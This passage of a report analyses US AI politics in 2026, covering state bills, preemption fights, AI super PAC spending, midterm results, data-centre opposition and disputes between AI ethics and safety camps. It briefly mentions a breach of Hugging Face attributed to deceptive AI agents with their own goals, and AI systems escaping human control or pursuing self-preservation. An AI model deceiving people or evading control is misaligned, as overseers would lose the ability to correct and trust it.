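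One of the state AI bills the White House opposed came from a Republican, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in their primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many factors can affect a local primary, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

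Preemption does not divide the parties neatly in Washington either. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a House proposal from members of both parties. That June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan then wrote the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the core of Fiefia's bill.

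Fiefia does want some federal rules. At a December panel, he said states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Trump and Thune in September 2026

By September 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and public warnings from the heads of AI companies, Republican senators' two most important leaders disagreed about AI guardrails, so a Republican who wanted to follow the party could have taken either position. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me", as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for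 Congress on AI*.

Two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed that developers install a way for people to shut their systems down in an emergency. The Senate blocked his bill that month, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran worked on a similar measure, which would also let three senior officials step in if an AI system was causing harm. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as "elusive" while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

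Two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed an accord with six technology companies that included voluntary ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, audits and company board oversight. Anthropic signed the accord seven months after Trump had banned its products from federal agencies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had therefore told his supporters that safety checks were acceptable as long as the companies ran them. He objected to compulsory checks, and Republicans opposed compulsion before they had any position on AI.

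On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". Few people adopted the new term. A review later that month found that Fox News, Newsmax and Breitbart, all conservative outlets, still wrote "Artificial Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2026). The new name could still cause confusion, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds human abilities. A Republican who hears a Democrat call for a ban on superintelligence may now think she wants to ban existing chatbots.

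Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### How the AI super PACs worked

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, spending it against candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. A legislator who sees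 this happen to a colleague may drop a bill before anyone spends money against her.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's main committee collected the money, while Think Big supported Democrats and American Mission supported Republicans. Each candidate therefore received help from a group that seemed to belong to their own side. A nonprofit, Build American AI, could run issue advertisements without naming its donors. A Republican strategist and a former Democratic aide led the network together.

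Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also had a leader from each party, the former representatives Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican). The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donation details come from Sledge and HR NEWS.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
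|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Named donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million); Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

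The success rates say little about which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost sure to win.

The totals are also less reliable than they appear. According to Sledge, Federal Election Commission records show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Both networks then largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election. Public First's own total of $63 million must therefore include either a great deal of late spending or money not spent directly on supporting or opposing candidates.

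Neither side is fully open about its money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Such a condition has limited force because a gift that pays for lobbying can free other money for campaigns.

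Both networks backed candidates of both parties, but their best-known donors gave mostly to Republicans. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone. Voters who followed the news would have had good reason to associate the AI industry with the Republican Party, however the super PACs were designed.

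Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 as a populist opponent of industry money, and it attacked members of both parties. It spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana whom American Mission supported. Both lost, Gomez to a candidate whom Guardrails Alliance had backed with $300,000. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* calls the group "AI-critical", which is more accurate than a label that also covers Public First, whose largest backers build and promote AI.

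### Alex Bores and the limits of money

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote the state's law on advanced AI, lost the June vote to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge's combined figure is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

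The side that supported Bores spent almost twice as much as the side that opposed him, which weakens the view, held by many people, that the result proved the industry could remove a politician who regulated it. The spending may still have hurt him if the attacks were more effective than the praise, or if Democratic voters disliked seeing any AI company's allies in the race. But one primary cannot settle that, because people had many other reasons for voting as they did.

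Leading the Future lost some of its support as a result of the victory. Many OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Democratic politicians could conclude from the race that writing an AI law might bring millions of dollars of attacks, and that the attackers were now unpopular with Democratic voters.

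Leading the Future acted as though it believed the second. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The exception was South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham was struggling even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her, by Politico's and TechCrunch's counts, but she lost. Stan (2026) writes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

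Campaign spending did not always win a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

### The November results

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats also gained six governorships. Candidates who had taken a hard line against data centres won the governorships for the party in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many are under construction, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote prominent AI laws in Colorado and California,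 won seats in the House with Public First's help.

Voters also decided directly on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, of which the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ, partly because some places were slow to report. The measures ranged from bans to limits on energy use and advisory votes. Twenty-one were in Ohio, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if many residents already object to a data centre, so the results overstate national opposition, though not by much. In an NBC exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

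In the same poll, 23% of respondents said AI and data centres had been crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, which gives the widely quoted total of 56%. MeriTalk reported that the figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans.

That 26-point gap is a difference in salience (how much attention an issue gets and how much it weighs in people's political choices), not in what people want. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre nearby, but mostly voted for Republicans anyway. Republicans in Ohio might have disliked a nearby data centre as much as their Democratic neighbours did, but they were less likely to say that it had affected their vote.

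### Did AI help decide the election?

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit poll at face value. Other conservative and libertarian writers did not, and cited other polls. The Cato Institute reported that fewer than 1% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A Gallup poll ranked the subject tenth out of 11, ahead only of climate change. Blaze Media (2026), a conservative outlet, cites Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who formerly worked in public policy at Google, who noted that AI ranked 19th in a Times/Siena survey.

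These results can all be correct, because the pollsters asked different questions. Suppose that 56 out of 100 voters call AI a crucial or major factor, and all 56 say the same about the cost of living. If a pollster then makes them pick one issue, all 56 may pick the cost of living, and AI will score zero. The exit poll shows that AI mattered to many voters, but the ranking shows that it was rarely their top issue.

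Voters' accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. Cohen's students followed their party but believed they had judged the policy on its details. A Texas Democrat who was always going to vote for her party could easily tell a pollster that data centres were crucial after hearing its candidate talk about them for months. In the exit poll, her answer would look the same as that of someone who switched parties because of a power bill.

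A simpler explanation for the size of the Democratic victory is that voters were unhappy with Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him and described voters who were unhappy about prices, his tariffs, his immigration measures and military action against Iran, but its account did not mention AI. Democrats also won in many places where they had said little about AI, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm.

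Blaze Media adds that Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support banning data centres. This is weak evidence because the comparison doesn't account for the states they ran in. For example, a Democrat who wins Texas by two points after promising to halt construction may have improved on the party's usual result far more than one who wins a safe Democratic state by 20 points without mentioning the issue. A fair test would compare each result with what the state's past votes predicted, and none of these accounts reports such a comparison.

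Two Texas Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Senate candidate Ken Paxton, turned against data centres and still lost. Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter" of AI development, but later said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed in name only, and a watchdog group found that the state was still issuing some permits. A late change of position may not help a politician whose party's president is saying the opposite. Nazzaro and Frazin write that several Republicans could not distance themselves from Trump's support for data centres.

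Opposition to data centres probably helped some Democrats in close races, but it is unlikely to account for much of a national swing of this size. Chow (2026) makes a similarly limited claim in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, saying that the opposition "helped shape key races". Stronger claims come mostly from people who gain from them. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and once managed a Republican senator's campaign, said that voters had overwhelmingly rejected Big Tech. He cited his own group's poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety, but few people would tell a pollster that they wanted a candidate who opposed it.

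### Data centres are a poor measure of fear about catastrophe

The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so nobody can tell how many of the 56% were thinking about dangerous models. Residents' complaints about data centres are mostly local. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists higher electricity bills, damage to land, air and water, noise, and secretive deals with local officials. People can share all of these complaints and still dismiss an AI system escaping human control as science fiction, while others who worry about loss of control can want a data centre for the tax revenue.

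CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. But "harm" in that question covers job losses, children's use of chatbots and fraud as well as catastrophe. The size of the pessimistic majority is also uncertain. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters nationally said in NBC's exit poll that AI will harm society more than it helps, while the Cato Institute quotes 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. All three states lean Republican, which may explain some of the difference.

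Some winners did talk about catastrophic risks from AI. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction. He was criticising their wealth and hypocrisy as much as the danger. Wiener's California law deals directly with catastrophic risk, but he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win whatever his views on AI. Annie Andrews, who defeated Graham in South Carolina, campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says that candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's safety, but it does not list catastrophic risk.

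The midterms brought in more legislators sympathetic to laws against catastrophic AI risk, but didn't show that voters had asked for such laws. This could matter when members of Congress have to choose between issues, because a new representative who promised to protect her district from higher electricity bills can keep that promise without voting on safety tests.

### Republicans since the election

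Since November more Republicans in Congress have spoken in favour of some regulation, but most of them had already leaned that way, and Trump has not changed his position. As of early December neither chamber had voted on a bill about catastrophic risk since the election, so the available evidence is mostly statements and memberships.

Hawley acted first, urging Senate Republicans in the week after the election to pass a moratorium on data centres before they lost their majority. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the House, has a bill that would do the same. Hawley was already the best-known Republican critic of the industry and had introduced a bill with Blumenthal in February to stop data centres from raising electricity bills, so his call was not a change of mind.

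Cruz's remarks are better evidence of a shift. After trying in 2025 to freeze state AI laws for ten years, he said in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He did not say what he would support, and he opposed a Democratic proposal to move the subject out of the committee he leads. In the House, Moran and two Democrats became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of November. The caucus plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

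Some Republican strategists also think the party chose the wrong argument. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to. If candidates come to agree with her, self-interest may lead them to change their argument.

Republicans have moved furthest towards regulation on chip sales to China, where it fits their existing views. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led both parties to demand tighter export controls. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, although Trump had personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate the chief executive. The restrictions would limit who can buy advanced chips but would not require American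 companies to test their models.

The administration still prefers to handle testing through the accord. On 3 December officials met the six companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments go further than what the White House was asking for a year earlier, but a company that fails to meet them breaks no law.

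The Democratic majority may also make cooperation harder. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. With 259 seats, House Democrats can pass the bill alone, so Obernolte, whose vote they needed in June, no longer has much influence over what it says.

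Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if all their own senators agreed. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. At the current count, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators as well as all their own members. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat because he thinks it will push Congress towards lighter rules. Supporters of stricter rules need either a bill that Trump would sign or many more Republicans willing to defy him than have done so yet.

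## Rival camps among researchers, companies and activists

People who want stricter rules for AI companies also disagree among themselves, and one of their longest disputes has little to do with either political party. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Three days after the letter appeared, four researchers whose work it cited attacked it, although they had criticised the AI industry for years.

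### Ethics and safety after the pause letter

The four, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, work in AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The letter came from people in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing disasters, including human extinction. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the four wrote that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do. They asked for rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

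They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they linked the institute with a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Someone could sign the letter without wanting any of that, so the four were partly judging the proposal by its association with the institute.

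Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected the complaints that each side makes about the other.

| Subject | Ethics researchers on safety researchers | Safety researchers on ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | They believe the hype and put probabilities on disasters without evidence | They dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument |
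| Priorities | Talk of extinction takes money and attention from present harms | Working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic |
| Character | They are a narrow elite who overlook harm to minorities | They accuse people unfairly of following a corrupt ideology |
| Conduct | They belittle work on bias as a "pet issue" | They use insults in place of arguments |

Some ethics researchers call the "corrupt ideology" TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas. They include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people today. Some critics trace all safety concerns to eugenics. Safety researchers answer that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who support doing so believe. They are right that a claim's origins do not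 make it false, but it is fair to ask about the values of people who want to decide how governments spend money.

Complaints about people's character distort the debate most, because they give others a reason to reject a warning before looking at it. An ethics researcher who would accept a test result from a colleague but reject the same result from a safety researcher is behaving much like a political partisan.

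### The case against the binary

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are stereotypes. Researchers in both want regulation, think that technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously, and seem to fear that design flaws will be hard to reverse. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Someone may think that AI will soon do most paid work but doubt that it could escape control, or fear extinction and resent the power of AI companies. The political left and right each contain people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

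Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. Safety researchers try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers put the worst off first.

The paper raises the concern that opinions will come to line up with camps, as they line up with parties in partisan sorting. A camp with mixed opinions contains "surprising validators", people who say openly that the other side is right about something. After sorting, such people become rare, and those who remain may keep quiet because they think they are alone. The paper's first version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), relays anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked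 people why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such blunt questions may be normal among safety researchers, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from news articles, blogs and social media posts, so it documents the quarrel better than it measures how many researchers take part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, gives the binary some support. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many in the tool cluster must share some of the concern. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.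 Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics overlaps more than the quarrel between the two camps suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found a great deal of safety research on immediate problems with current systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models, but it found that the two fields work in isolation from each other.

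### What has changed since 2023

Both camps have grown and taken on new concerns. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that safety advocates now also worry about job losses, child safety and companies gaining too much power. Ethics researchers have become part of a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety.

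The rival camps share far more concerns than they did in 2023, but they are still hostile to each other. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes researchers still going back and forth between future risk and present harm. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that some ethics advocates still regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction.

The evidence on the camps' main factual disagreement has also changed. In 2023, ethics researchers could describe deceptive AI agents with their own goals as imaginary. The breach of Hugging Face made that harder to say, although it did not prove that such agents could permanently escape control.

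### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. People often apply it to effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The movement first focused on global poverty, but many of its leading thinkers later came to see AI as the most pressing threat to humanity's survival.

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some adopted the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in late 2022. Justen quotes an early statement of their philosophy about following the "will of the universe" towards ever greater intelligence. Investors such as Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version that focused more on economic growth than on thermodynamics. Fewer people have used the name since 2024, but their opposition to regulation now has support in the Trump administration.

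A label lets a listener guess a speaker's whole position from one remark. For example, a biologist might say that developers should have to test whether their models help people make weapons. A listener who labels her a "doomer" may then conclude, though she has said none of this, that she expects extinction, wants to halt all AI development, is an effective altruist and votes Democrat.

Such guesses are often wrong as a set, even when each is likely to be right. Suppose 70% of a camp's members hold each of five positions. If the positions were unrelated, only about 17% of members (0.7 to the fifth power) would hold all five. In practice the positions are somewhat correlated, so the share would be higher, but a listener who assumed that a member held all five would still often be wrong.

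A label can be a poor guide to a person's history. Eliezer Yudkowsky is perhaps the best-known "doomer", but in the late 1990s he wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, and in 2010 he introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major investor. WVIA lists him as an effective altruist and says that effective altruists differ from "safetyists" mainly in funding research instead of doing it, but the institute he co-founded does research.

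The labels also leave out people who reject both outlooks. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" that may transform society, as electricity did, without bringing utopia or extinction. *AI discourse analyzed* sorted about 740 Twitter accounts by their views on AI and found five main groups. The exact number deserves little weight because an AI system summarised the accounts' posts before the sorting, but two labels clearly would not have covered all the accounts.

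Politicians use camp names to mark a group that people can define themselves against. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The administration was attacking people who warn about AI, but the Republican senator Josh Hawley had already used "Americanism" for the opposite purpose. According to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*, he said that it could not coexist with "the transhumanist revolution", by which he meant the technology elite's supposed plan to enhance human beings with AI. Left-leaning ethics researchers have attacked the same philosophy.

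### The split among safety advocates

Safety advocates disagree about whether to work with the companies building advanced AI. Anthropic attracts the strongest feelings because senior staff left OpenAI to found it, reportedly over safety, and it now builds some of the most capable models. Critics call this hypocrisy, while defenders say that only a leading company can test safety methods on the newest systems, press competitors to match its commitments, and warn governments early.

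Personal and financial ties make the defence harder to judge. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. He reportedly moved his stake, worth more than $500 million, to a separate nonprofit in 2025. Many of the defenders would find it awkward to change their minds, though this doesn't prove them wrong.

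The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway. Camp B opposes the race. He says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. People from both camps signed a 2023 statement that called extinction from AI a global priority. Tegmark then invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did.

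One reader worried that naming the groups would make them more real and leave less room for nuanced views, and called the title itself polarising. The reader also said the division ignores the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. Others replied that, for now, supporters of both positions want to stop the race. Another reader proposed an additional camp for people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe, and so want to support both efforts. Somebody answered that this camp was "fake", because nearly everyone who claims to belong to it really supports racing.

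Once people expect everyone to belong to a camp, they start to suspect that anyone who expresses uncertainty is hiding an allegiance. But a commenter from OpenAI thought "superintelligence" was too vague a term to base a law on and expected a ban to drive development into secrecy, so he didn't sign the 2025 statement.

One of Tegmark's supporters said that the old alliance had hidden a conflict between people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it, and politicians do need to know which group is advising them. But the name "race to superintelligence safely" describes a company's chief executive better than an outside researcher who regrets the race and hopes to make its results less dangerous. The distinction is also less clear now that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown and the company funds a network that campaigns for binding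 rules.

### Six factions and two parties

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six groups. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, an advocacy body, so her guide is a participant's account. In the table, the beliefs of the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists come from her guide, and those of AI Ethics and the MAGA Populists (from Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement) come from WVIA. The last column is a rough reading of both sources and Justen's.

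| Faction | Main belief or aim | Closest party |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, and one light federal law should replace state laws | Republicans, especially the White House |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules now | Neither; it courts both |
| AI Ethics | Harms that AI already causes should come first | Democrats, loosely |
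| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, and the industry's money should be politically toxic | Democrats |
| MAGA Populists | AI threatens jobs, children and religious values | Republicans, often against the White House |
| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns | Neither |

AI Safety and the AI Populists want different things from the parties, although news reports often group them as "pro-safety". AI Safety wants both parties to take up the issue, while the AI Populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. If the populists succeed, a Republican who supports safety tests will seem to be helping the Democrats.

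Even the word "safety" means different things to different factions. In an earlier edition, Gage wrote that it means preventing extinction to the AI Safety camp, preventing discrimination to the AI Ethics camp and protecting children to the MAGA Populists. The Tech Right sees it as an excuse for rules that favour large companies. A poll that asks whether people support "AI safety" may therefore find agreement that would disappear once someone drafted a bill.

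The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three camps among conservatives alone. Sceptics, including Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, are often religious or populist and worry about workers, families and the power of a small elite. Techno-optimists, such as Andreessen and Trump's former adviser David Sacks, want AI developed quickly and see the US as in a race with China. They are the smallest group but have money and access to the government. Most elected Republicans are in between. They favour business and dislike regulation but will make small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity. According to the article, this middle group is the easiest to persuade.

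The two guides disagree about Alliance for a Better Future. Gage lists the group as a pro-AI ally of the Tech Right. The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, who compares unrestrained AI development to a runaway train. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a group can back the industry's preferred candidates and still want limits on chatbots for children.

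### Alliances across party lines

Populists on the left and right agree more about who is to blame than about what to do. In September 2026 Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon joined Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI companies. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete break with China on AI. A treaty needs China's cooperation, so the two could easily oppose the same bill but fail to agree on an alternative.

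Such alliances work best when the aim is to block something, as when populists from both parties fought the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Surveillance may produce another alliance. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, was looking for common ground on surveillance with libertarian Republicans. The same article describes Humans First, an organisation that claims to speak for Trump's base on AI. A source told Axios that nobody in the organisation had any influence in the White House.

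Activists also divide over their members' interests, and these disputes do not closely follow party lines. Construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, while a teachers' union helps to fund a group that attacks the industry's political allies. Some child safety campaigners want companies to check users' ages, but digital rights groups oppose this because everyone would have to show identification.

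### How partisans see AI companies

The Harris Poll, a polling company, ranks the reputations of 100 well-known American brands each year. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall against OpenAI's 68th, had a gap of only 1 point. The average gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to a separate Axios (2026) report, so Anthropic looked about as politically neutral as they did.

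The OpenAI result is more reliable than the Anthropic one. Axios (2026) reports that about 325 people rated each company. If 120 of them were Democrats and 120 were Republicans, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap would then be too large to put down to chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction. The survey ran from 13 February to 3 March, which overlapped with Anthropic's dispute with the government, so it does not show how Republicans saw the company once they had had time to absorb Trump's ban on its products.

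People rated only companies they said they knew, which probably raised Anthropic's rating. In a May poll of 1,566 registered voters, more people viewed both Anthropic and OpenAI negatively than positively, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Asked which of eight companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Anthropic may be well regarded by people who follow AI but little known to everyone else.

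### Why people doubt a company's warnings

A company's political image can affect how seriously people take its warnings. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, ChatGPT persuaded people less after they read a warning that tied OpenAI's chief executive to the party they opposed. A Republican who accepts Trump's description of Anthropic as a radical-left company might likewise discount its test results, and a Democrat who sees OpenAI as Trump's ally might discount OpenAI's.

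People who like a company may not share its leaders' fears. In an October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet Republicans think better of most AI companies, and the heads of some of those companies had just warned of catastrophe. Perhaps Trump's dismissal of such warnings had more influence. Or perhaps people who trust a company are more likely to believe its warnings but less frightened by them, because they also trust it to keep its products under control.

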